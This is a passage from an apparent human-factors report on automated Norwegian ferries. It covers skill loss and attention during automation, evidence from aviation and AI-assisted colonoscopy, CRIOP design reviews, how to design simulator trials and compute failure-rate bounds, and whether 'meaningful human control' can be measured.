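| Losing track of the situation | The navigator is watching but hasn't worked out where the sailing boat is heading | Better displays, a share in the decisions, time to catch up |
| Losing attention | The navigator is thinking about dinner | Shorter watches, alarms, a second person |
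| Losing skill | The navigator knows what to do but does it badly | Practice |

### Losing track of the situation

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the first problem in an experiment published in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, and the system then failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Participants' awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness probably fell because people shifted from active to passive processing, receiving a decision instead of using the information to make one.

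Bainbridge had similarly argued that an operator's mental picture of a plant consists mainly of predictions and decisions they have already made, not raw readings. This picture takes time to build, which is why operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over. An operator who has to act within a minute can't build it in time.

It makes more sense to leave the operator some real decisions during automatic operation than to rely on steering practice. Practice won't solve the problem, because even a captain who steers well needs to know where the other ships are. If the navigator chose which side to pass another ship on and let the automation carry out the manoeuvre, for example, they would have to work out where that ship was going.

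### Losing attention

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews research on mind wandering, the psychological term for thinking about something unrelated to the task. It reports estimates that people's minds wander between 24 and 60 percent of the time. Mind wandering is more common during easy, long or monotonous tasks. In a flight simulator study by Casner and Schooler, pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they had no interaction with the system. The automation gave them time to plan ahead, but they tended to think about other things.

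Gouraud and colleagues also describe an influential experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues on how people supervise automation that sometimes fails. The participants, who weren't pilots, had to keep a simulated aircraft on target, manage its fuel and monitor its engines. When they did all three tasks by hand, they noticed more than 70 percent of engine problems. They noticed far fewer when automation monitored the engines and they had to catch its failures while doing the other two tasks. But when supervising the automation was their only task, their performance didn't drop.

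Parasuraman and colleagues took this as evidence of complacency, though Dekker and Hollnagel would say that "complacency" only renames the missed failures. Either way, the result suggests that a navigator who supervises an automatic crossing shouldn't also do paperwork. But a navigator with nothing else to do may get bored, as some on the ferries did, and their mind may start to wander. Gouraud and colleagues say it isn't clear whether complacency leads to mind wandering or the other way round.

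Shorter turns at the controls are a sensible precaution, although watching for 30 minutes instead of 5 made only a slight difference to performance in the NTNU ferry simulator. Adding false failures to keep people alert is probably a mistake. Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting the system.

### What airline pilots remember

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and recorded the pilots' mistakes. About every two minutes, they also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight.

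The pilots' hand-flying skills had lasted fairly well, although only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and its on-screen steering guidance switched off. When the pilots flew this way as they approached the airport area, they strayed off course on one of 48 occasions. They missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots on seven of 48, compared with four of 48 when the autopilot was flying.

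The 16 pilots found it much harder to navigate with radio beacons instead of the computer, a skill none of them practised. Four failed to set the course for the final approach, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one completed the exercise without any of the errors the researchers recorded.

Casner and colleagues had expected this pattern because of a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The trainees had kept their manual skills surprisingly well but had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

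Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind wandering could account for about 31 percent (0.56²) of the variance in errors between pilots. With only 16 pilots, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the computer is doing gradually forget how to do it themselves. Inattention on many uneventful flights could therefore eventually cause a loss of skill.

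Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on and 7 percent with all the aids off. But they used the autopilot only for the arrival, which is less hectic than the landing approach, so the automation may not explain the whole difference. The researchers tested each pilot on only one day, so they couldn't show that anyone had got worse at navigating without a computer. Some of the pilots may never have been very good at it.

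Ferry crews may therefore be practising the wrong thing. When navigators steer by hand with the radar and electronic chart switched on, they practise moving the thrusters, which may be the skill that fades more slowly. They may get much less practice at working out the ship's position without the chart, or at recognising that an instrument is wrong. The comparison is imperfect, because bringing a 140-metre ferry alongside a quay in wind may take more delicate timing than following a course in a 747.

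### Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 shows how hard it can be to tell these problems apart after an accident. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors at cruising altitude, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three pilots identified the stall in time. The false speed readings lasted less than a minute, but the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

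Veitch and colleagues present the accident as an example of skill degradation. They quote French investigators, who listed "The absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling" as one contributing cause. But the pilots had never learned this skill, so they could not have lost it. More hand flying at low altitude would not necessarily have helped, because an aircraft handles differently in thin air. The pilots also lost track of the situation, and the captain, who arrived partway through, had to work out what was happening.

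Casner and colleagues simulated a similar fault by making all the airspeed readings wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five increased thrust. Half the pilots got no more than two warnings, and the other half got between 4 and 13. Almost all of them eventually diagnosed the problem.

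Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better in any of the simulated instrument failures. Casner and colleagues think airlines may keep training pilots on the same few faults. If so, a ferry company that gives its crew the same simulator exercise every year may mostly be teaching them how to do that exercise.

### Doctors who worked with AI

Some of the most discussed recent evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that could become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use such a system (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The system was active only on some days.

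Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. In roughly the first three months after its introduction, they found one in only 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it. The doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it.

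The decline in unaided detection may have other causes. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists as a result. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different kinds of patients. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything that had changed.

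A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp (a growth of any type) measuring 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
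|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. However, the statistical uncertainty for the experienced doctors allows for a fall to about 23 percent, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs further testing, which seems right.

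Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore disappear once people stop using the AI. The Polish doctors may have been paying less attention without losing any skill, or they may have lost some skill that working without AI for a while might have restored.

If the Polish result holds up, it would cast doubt on whether regular manual practice is enough to keep ferry crews able to take over. The doctors had plenty of unaided practice, since they still did 47 percent of their examinations without AI after it was introduced. The *Korsvika*'s crews steer by hand on a similar share of crossings, about 30 to 50 percent. Regular practice may not be enough if people treat the unaided work as a lapse in normal service and give it less care.

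### The two ferries

Henrik told Veitch and colleagues that the *Korsvika*'s crew began steering by hand "at least twice per shift so as not to forget how that works". The shipowner later wrote the practice into its procedures. After a lot of automatic sailing, Henrik needed to steer a couple of times to get the feel of it again. Robin said that someone returning from holiday may steer for the whole shift.

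Suppose the ferry makes ten crossings in a shift. If 50 to 70 percent are automatic, the crew steers three to five by hand. They might do two of those for practice and the rest because of wind, traffic or personal preference.

Magnus said that the crew of the *Vikhammer* used automatic crossing "every day, every trip". His reason was energy consumption, not a belief that practice was unnecessary. The *Korsvika* had more automation, since only it could also dock automatically, yet its crew steered more. A company's rules and a crew's habits can affect how much practice the crew gets more than the equipment does.

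Veitch and colleagues conclude that skill can fade within days, that regular practice counters this, and that the *Vikhammer*'s crew had probably lost more skill than the other crew. This is plausible, but nobody tested how well either crew could handle a ferry. Henrik reported a loss of feel, which may or may not affect how the ship moves. Officers on Norwegian ships also worry about losing their skills, but their worry doesn't show how much skill they have lost, if any.

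Even a test of both crews on the same day would leave some doubt, because the ferries had different owners and the researchers interviewed only two people from the *Vikhammer*. One crew might have been better before the automation arrived. The *Vikhammer*'s navigators also presumably still docked by hand, which would have kept them in practice at some of the hardest ship-handling. Magnus may have been rusty at steering across open water but quite good at docking.

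### Does more automation make takeovers worse?

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that as automation did more of the work, people generally performed better in normal operation but worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. It therefore seems natural to expect worse takeovers on a ferry with more automation.

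In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that this applies to complex workplaces, because only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. They found little sign of a consistent pattern in those four. They also tested licensed operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator, using four levels of automation for the operating procedures. More automation had no clear effect on the operators' performance or workload, and their situation awareness improved.

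Practitioners have had doubts too. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

David Kaber, to whom Jamieson and Skraaning were responding, accepted that the experimental results were inconsistent. But he still found the levels useful, wanted more detailed versions, and was reluctant to discard them without a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that an approach with 65 years of unreliable predictions may rest on the wrong concepts. After Jamieson and Skraaning published the nuclear experiment in full, Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues argued in 2020 that it wasn't a proper test of the lumberjack effect. They criticised the type of automation and the measure of situation awareness, and thought the experiment might have been too small. They also said the operators'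 own ratings gave the effect some support.

The realistic studies contain very little evidence about takeovers. Of the five that Jamieson and Skraaning compare, including their own, only one, a study of air traffic controllers, reports how people performed when they returned to manual control, and it found no effect. The other results mostly concern normal operation and situation awareness. So Jamieson and Skraaning are right that nobody has established the trade-off in complex workplaces, but these studies don't show that it is absent.

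A ferry company has to look at what its navigators do and how well they do it, rather than assume that a lower level of automation will keep them capable or that a higher one will make them helpless.

### Planning the practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that idea seemed "laughable". The *Korsvika*'s crew arrived at much the same arrangement for themselves. A company that wanted to cover more than basic steering could start with something like this:

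| What to practise | How often | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a normal crossing | Twice a shift, and more after a holiday | On the ferry |
| Steering and docking in strong wind | Whenever it occurs, within agreed limits | On the ferry, after a simulator session |
| Finding the ferry's position without the electronic chart | Monthly | On the ferry in clear weather, while a second navigator watches the chart |
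| Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault | Every three months, with a different fault each time | In a simulator |

Nobody has established the best intervals for ferry crews, so the last two are guesses, though both are shorter than the four months after which Mengelkoch and colleagues found a marked decline. Aviation rules also allow for the difference between hand skills and thinking skills. Casner and colleagues note that pilots without passengers may fly by sight after almost two years of inactivity, but may not fly on instruments after more than six months.

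The weather in which navigators steer by hand matters as much as the number of crossings they steer. Suppose a navigator is responsible for five crossings a shift, works 150 shifts a year, and meets strong wind on 5 percent of crossings, or about 38 a year. A navigator who steers two in every five crossings regardless of the weather will steer about 15 of the windy ones by hand. One who follows the *Korsvika*'s rule of thumb, "if it's blowing, we steer manually", will steer all 38. A company that discouraged discretionary takeovers to save energy would therefore also reduce practice in the conditions where its navigators most need it.

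Some failures, such as losing thruster power near the quay, are too dangerous to rehearse with passengers aboard, but operators can rehearse them in a simulator. Bainbridge thought that even a very basic simulator could teach how a process generally behaves. Learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies for extreme situations rather than specific responses. She considered it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

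Live practice may cost less than companies fear. If steering by hand uses 5 percent more energy and the crew does it on two crossings out of ten, total consumption rises by 1 percent. Simulator training takes navigators off the ferry. Training eight navigators for two days a year takes 16 working days, and the company also has to pay for the simulator. Where a contract sets targets for automatic crossings, as the one for Lavik–Oppedal reportedly does, it should exempt practice crossings.

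Practice takes more staff time for operators on land. Someone responsible for six ferries who steers two 25-minute crossings by hand needs a colleague to watch the other five for 50 minutes. Much of the practice will probably take place in simulators instead. That may work for people who have spent years on a bridge. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The first remote operators may also cope well because of their years on a bridge, and a company could easily conclude from their success that the next ones need less training.

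## Testing the arrangement before and during service

A ferry company can give its navigators clear displays, plenty of warning and regular practice, and still not know whether they will take over well. Before the ferry enters service, the company can review the design with the people who will use it and then test them in a simulator. Once the ferry is in service, the company has to rely mostly on records, which are easy to misread.

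### The CRIOP review

CRIOP (Crisis Intervention and Operability analysis) is a Norwegian method for reviewing control rooms. Oil companies supported work on the first version, which came out in 1990. The current version, *CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025), also covers ships' bridges and control centres for autonomous ships.

A review has two main parts. In the first, a group works through seven checklists, which cover general questions, control and safety systems, job organisation, layout, working environment, procedures, and training. The checklists contain 236 questions, all worded so that "yes" is the good answer. One is whether the operator can easily take over from an automated system "in the event of an emergency or system failure". Under the same heading, the group checks whether operators can override actions they think inappropriate, and whether periods of manual control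 keep them involved.

In the second part, the group talks through a few events in detail. It charts each one, with a row for every person or thing that affects the outcome and time running from left to right. Arrows show which events caused which. For each thing the operator does, the group asks what the operator would notice, understand and expect to happen next, and how a different action could have caused harm. These questions follow Endsley's model of situation awareness.

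The group should include two or preferably three operators, at least one of them very experienced, as well as engineers and a human factors specialist. A neutral leader runs the discussion and someone else takes notes. Johnsen and colleagues suggest four consecutive days, with about half of that time for the checklists. At the end, participants vote on which problems matter most, and each agreed action gets a deadline and a person responsible.

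The checklists alone would take an estimated 22 hours, so Johnsen and colleagues advise the project team to fill them in beforehand and spend the meeting on the "no" answers. This saves time but could hide the disagreements that a takeover review should find. If a designer believes that taking over is easy and answers "yes", the captains may never get to discuss it. It would be safer to have operators answer the takeover questions separately and then discuss every answer that differs.

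In the second part, which Johnsen and colleagues present as a way to explore "work as done", people sit in a meeting room and only describe what they do, or what they think they would do. Managers may be there, and a captain who lets two docking alarms pass might not mention it in front of them. The interviews and observation described earlier should therefore come first.

Researchers have tried the method on ferries. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* describes an adapted version of the second part, applied to a prototype control screen. Hoem (2022) argues in *Risk assessment in the design phase of maritime autonomous ships* that this kind of assessment can help settle which functions belong to the operator and which to the system. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Remote Operations of Automated Passenger Ferries*, Park, Johnsen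 and colleagues (2025) applied CRIOP to a remote operations centre, using experience from the *Estelle* in Stockholm. Johnsen helped write both this study and the CRIOP handbook, so a trial by people who don't develop the method would be more convincing.

### One takeover in a CRIOP review

The handbook includes seven example scenarios for remotely controlled ferries: a fire, a collision, a person in the water, an evacuation, a loss of stability, a passenger emergency and a lost connection. None of them involves someone taking over on an ordinary crossing. The advice on choosing scenarios also favours events that could cause a major accident and put operators under stress, so it would probably exclude a case such as a captain steering across the waves for passengers' comfort.

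A team can avoid this problem by asking what could go wrong during such a takeover. For example, the navigator of a ferry like the *Korsvika* might have steered by hand in wind to a position some way north of the normal route, while the lookout is below helping a passenger who has fallen. The ferry's owner may require two people on the bridge, but Johnsen and colleagues recommend scenarios in which several safeguards fail and somebody is missing.

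| | Start | 5 minutes later | 6 minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | Presses MANUAL and steers across the waves | Presses AUTO CROSS | Has to notice the boat and take over again |
| Lookout | Goes below | Still below | Still below |
| Automation | Stops steering | Turns back towards the route and speeds up | Heads for a boat it can't detect |
| Sailing boat | Well clear | Sails between the ferry and its route | 300 metres ahead |

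The group then tests the arrows. Pressing AUTO CROSS was necessary but not sufficient for the danger to arise, because the boat also had to be there with nobody watching it. The group next considers the navigator, who can see the boat only through the window. The screen shows that the automation is working normally, which could be falsely reassuring. The navigator may also expect the ferry to rejoin its route gradually, but it turns straight back.

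The group also has to ask whether there is enough time. If the ferry is doing 12 knots, or 6.2 metres a second, and needs 150 metres to stop, the navigator has about

*(300 − 150) / 6.2 = 24 seconds*

to notice the boat and act.

The remedy could be a rule that the navigator must wait for the lookout before pressing AUTO CROSS, or a screen that shows the path back to the route and requires the navigator to approve it. Johnsen and colleagues rank design changes above rules and training because design changes depend less on people remembering what to do. They would also want the group to consider removing the problem, perhaps with an automatic route for rough weather that makes the changeover unnecessary.

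The chart is easy to understand, which helps captains and programmers discuss it together. But it follows one chain of events, and automation can fail in ways nobody in the room has thought of. SINTEF's *MAS*, the plan for a research project on improving CRIOP, calls the charting method "simplistic" and proposes trying STPA, the more systematic hazard analysis described earlier, alongside it. An STPA team would have asked what happens if somebody presses AUTO CROSS too early, even if nobody had imagined the sailing boat.

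All this is worth doing early, because a path display is easier to add to a drawing than to a working ferry. Johnsen and colleagues give round, illustrative figures for a change that costs $10 to $100 while people are still analysing the job and $10,000 to $100,000 once the control room is in use.

### What a simulator trial needs

A CRIOP group can discover that the navigator has 24 seconds, but only a trial can show whether a navigator who has been steering in waves for five minutes will notice the boat in that time.

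Participants should be people who do the job or are about to start it. They should include operators who have just come back from holiday and those who rarely steer, because the keenest volunteers are probably not the slowest operators. Students or video game players can help find faults in a screen, but they have different habits and nothing to lose professionally.

The sessions also need long quiet periods. A participant who arrives at a simulator expects something to happen, and if it always happens within ten minutes, the trial measures how fast people respond when they are waiting for an event. Two-hour sessions would be closer to real work, and in perhaps half of them nothing should happen. Participants can agree beforehand to surprises without knowing what they will be or when they will come. During the sessions, participants should have the same paperwork, radio calls and interruptions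 as in service.

An alarm should prompt only some of the takeovers in the trial. For boats that the automation can't detect, timing starts when a lookout could first have seen them. The trial should also include boats that turn away by themselves, because otherwise an operator who takes over every time would get a perfect score.

Discretionary takeovers are harder to test because they have no deadline and often no single right answer. The researchers could tell a navigator that an ambulance is aboard, or show passengers struggling to stand on a rolling deck, and leave the decision to the navigator. They would record whether the navigator took over, how well the ferry handled, what happened to any other ships the navigator was supervising, and whether control returned safely to the automation. Experienced captains could watch the recordings and judge whether each decision was reasonable. If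 the company has targets for automatic crossings, the navigators should know that the targets apply in the simulator too. Otherwise they may take over more freely in the trial than they could at work.

Finally, the researchers should publish every response time, including the slowest, and count anyone who never responded. Leaving out a participant who "didn't complete the task" removes the most important result. The slowest time is also more informative in a larger trial. With 59 independent trials, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one response will be among the slowest 5 percent that would ever occur:

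*1 − 0.95^59 = 0.95*

To have the same chance of seeing one of the slowest 1 percent, the researchers would need 299 trials.

### How many successful trials are enough?

Suppose everyone in a trial takes over in time. The true failure rate may still be well above zero, because a small group can be lucky. If each takeover has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is

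*(1 − p)^n*

Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

If the true failure rate were higher than this, a trial of that size would have had more than a 95 percent chance of at least one failure.

| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
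| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If more than about 30 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The NTNU ferry simulator experiment had 32 participants, so even if all of them had taken over in time, the true failure rate could still have been as high as one in 11. Four successes out of four in one of the experiment's conditions would be compatible with a failure rate above one half.

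Suppose a ferry has to avoid small boats twice a day, or 730 times a year. A failure rate of 9 percent would mean about 65 late takeovers a year, and even 1 percent would mean about seven. Most of these wouldn't end in a collision, since the people in the other boat can also turn away, but nobody would want to rely on that.

Trials take a lot of operators' time. With one event in every other two-hour session, 299 events would need 598 sessions, which is almost 1,200 hours, or about 150 eight-hour days. If there is one failure, the team needs 473 trials instead of 299 to show that the failure rate is below 1 percent. It also has to set the number of trials in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good will usually get such results eventually.

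The formula is valid only if the trials are independent, which they aren't if the same eight people do all of them. One navigator's success in 40 events is little evidence of how the next one hired will perform. Even if eight randomly chosen navigators all perform well, as many as 31 percent of all navigators might not. This matters less on a ferry with only eight officers, because the company can test them all, but it also has to test new officers as they arrive.

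Autonomous ferries in Norway need permission from the Norwegian Maritime Authority, according to *Hazards and Risks of Automated Passenger Ferry Operations in Norway*. A trial with 32 people is useful to a regulator because it can reveal a confusing screen or a warning that is much too short, and a single failure may justify a change. But a small trial without failures can't show that failures are rare, so it shouldn't be the main evidence for a design in which a late takeover would be disastrous.

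A fallback state helps a great deal here. If operators fail to take over at most 9 percent of the time, and the ferry then fails to stop itself 1 percent of the time, both fail together in

*0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009*

of cases, or about one in 1,100. This works only if the two failures have unrelated causes. For boats that the sensors miss, the fallback state adds nothing, and the operator's failure rate is the one that counts.

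### What to record in service

Once the ferry is running, the company collects evidence much faster. At two small-boat takeovers a day, it will have 299 in five months. But it will have no record of a late takeover that ends without a collision unless somebody has decided what counts as late. The company could log how close each boat came and use the ferry's cameras to check when the boat first became visible.

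Other records can show whether the operator's job is drifting away from what the designers planned.

| Record | Possible warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of crossings under automatic control | A steady rise, which means less practice | Calm weather also raises it, and an average hides individuals |
| Time since each operator last took manual control | A long gap | Ten seconds of steering in calm water resets the clock |
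| Reasons for takeovers | Comfort and practice disappear from the list | People may give whichever reason causes them least trouble |
| Alerts acknowledged without action | A rise, which may mean that people no longer take them seriously | Doing nothing may be right, or the operator may already have acted |

These records are useful only if the company can compare them with what it expected. It should write down its expectations during approval, for example that 60 percent of crossings will be automatic and that every officer will steer twice a shift. With 600 crossings a month, chance alone would move the automatic share by about 4 percentage points either way. A rise to 75 percent would therefore need another explanation, which could be calm weather in July.

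The crew's average can look normal even when some officers never steer. If six officers steer half their crossings and two steer none, 62.5 percent of crossings are automatic, well within the 50 to 70 percent that Veitch and colleagues reported for the *Korsvika*. The company needs the figure for each officer, and preferably also each officer's figure in strong wind.

Captains' reasons for steering manually are the hardest thing to record honestly. If a menu offers only "traffic", "weather" and "fault", a captain who steered manually because of an ambulance will pick one of them even though none applies. If manual crossings cost the company money, captains will probably choose "traffic" more often, since nobody can object to avoiding a collision. Adding an option for "my own judgement", with no explanation required, would make the other answers more reliable.

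Counts of unanswered or merely acknowledged alerts need similar care. If the supplier gave crews a separate button for waiting in a queue, the number of ignored docking alarms would fall immediately, even though the crews were queuing as before. If the supplier removes unnecessary alarms, the share that people ignore may fall while the number of important alarms they miss stays the same.

Johnsen and colleagues added a question to CRIOP in 2025 about whether a control room tracks its alarms over time, after Norway's offshore regulator found poor follow-up. They also recommend a new review after a year in service, focused on risky tasks that people now do differently from the plan. The records are useful for choosing those tasks but not for judging individual captains, who would soon learn to produce the right numbers.

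### Can anyone measure "meaningful human control"?

Some of the same Norwegian researchers want reviews to assess more broadly whether people have "meaningful human control" of the system. The phrase became common in debates about autonomous weapons from around 2010, and researchers later applied it to self-driving cars. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, define it as the ability of a system, including its people and organisation, "to be controlled by humans to avoid accidents". They mean accidents that affect health, safety, security or the environment, and they add that the system must work within the limits of what people can do.

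They consider this more useful than "human oversight", the European Union AI Act's term, because it covers the whole organisation as well as the ability to monitor and interrupt a machine. A company would have to analyse the operators' tasks, test the design with users from the start, keep workloads reasonable, train people for rare events and, after an accident, look for design flaws before blaming anyone. Ocean Autonomy reports that a stop button alone would give only the appearance of control.

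This is a sensible list, and a company that did everything on it would probably have safer takeovers, but it may not amount to a test. In CRIOP, the group answers yes or no to whether the system supports meaningful human control, with some points to check listed under the question. There is no score or pass mark, so two competent groups could disagree about the same ferry. One of the points is whether users have approved the training and testing for critical situations. Their approval is useful, but people can approve of a system and still fail to take over from it in time.

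Time is the only requirement with a numerical value. Johnsen and Park suggest allowing an operator between 2 and 10 minutes to deal with something unexpected. The 10 minutes comes from an alarm guideline under which an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour. That guideline limits workload and doesn't show that understanding one alarm takes 10 minutes. The 2 minutes comes mainly from US Airways Flight 1549, which lost power in both engines after hitting birds in 2009. The pilots took about two minutes to decide to land on the Hudson River, which Johnsen and Park regard as exceptionally fast. But the captain had taken over the controls from his first officer within about 15 seconds of the bird strike, so taking over and deciding what to do next can be separate steps with very different deadlines.

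A 2-minute minimum would also rule out much of what ferry navigators do successfully. A navigator who has been watching a sailing boat for some time may need only a few seconds to take over when it turns the wrong way. The rule makes more sense for an operator on land who hasn't looked at that ferry for an hour. A single threshold for both would be wrong for at least one of them.

Johnsen and Park write that accidents reveal the quality of meaningful human control. But if an investigator infers from the accident alone that people lacked control, citing that lack of control does not explain the accident. Dekker and Hollnagel made the same objection to "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness". Johnsen and Park themselves warn against blaming an operator for losing situation awareness, and the same caution should apply to their term.

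The best way to test "meaningful human control" is to measure its parts separately, for one takeover at a time. For the sailing boat, a team can compare the slowest response with the time available, stop the simulator and ask the navigator where the boat is heading, and check that MANUAL still works when the main computer has failed. Everyone would recognise a failure in any of these tests. The term is a convenient name for passing all of them and a reminder to include staffing and training, but the evidence comes from the separate results.

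Even that would leave out some discretionary takeovers. The definition concerns accidents, so it covers steering by hand to stop passengers falling, but arguably not to make them comfortable or to get a patient to hospital sooner. A ferry could meet every requirement while its captains felt unable to take over from automation that was working. An assessor can find out by asking them when they last took over in that situation and whether anyone complained.
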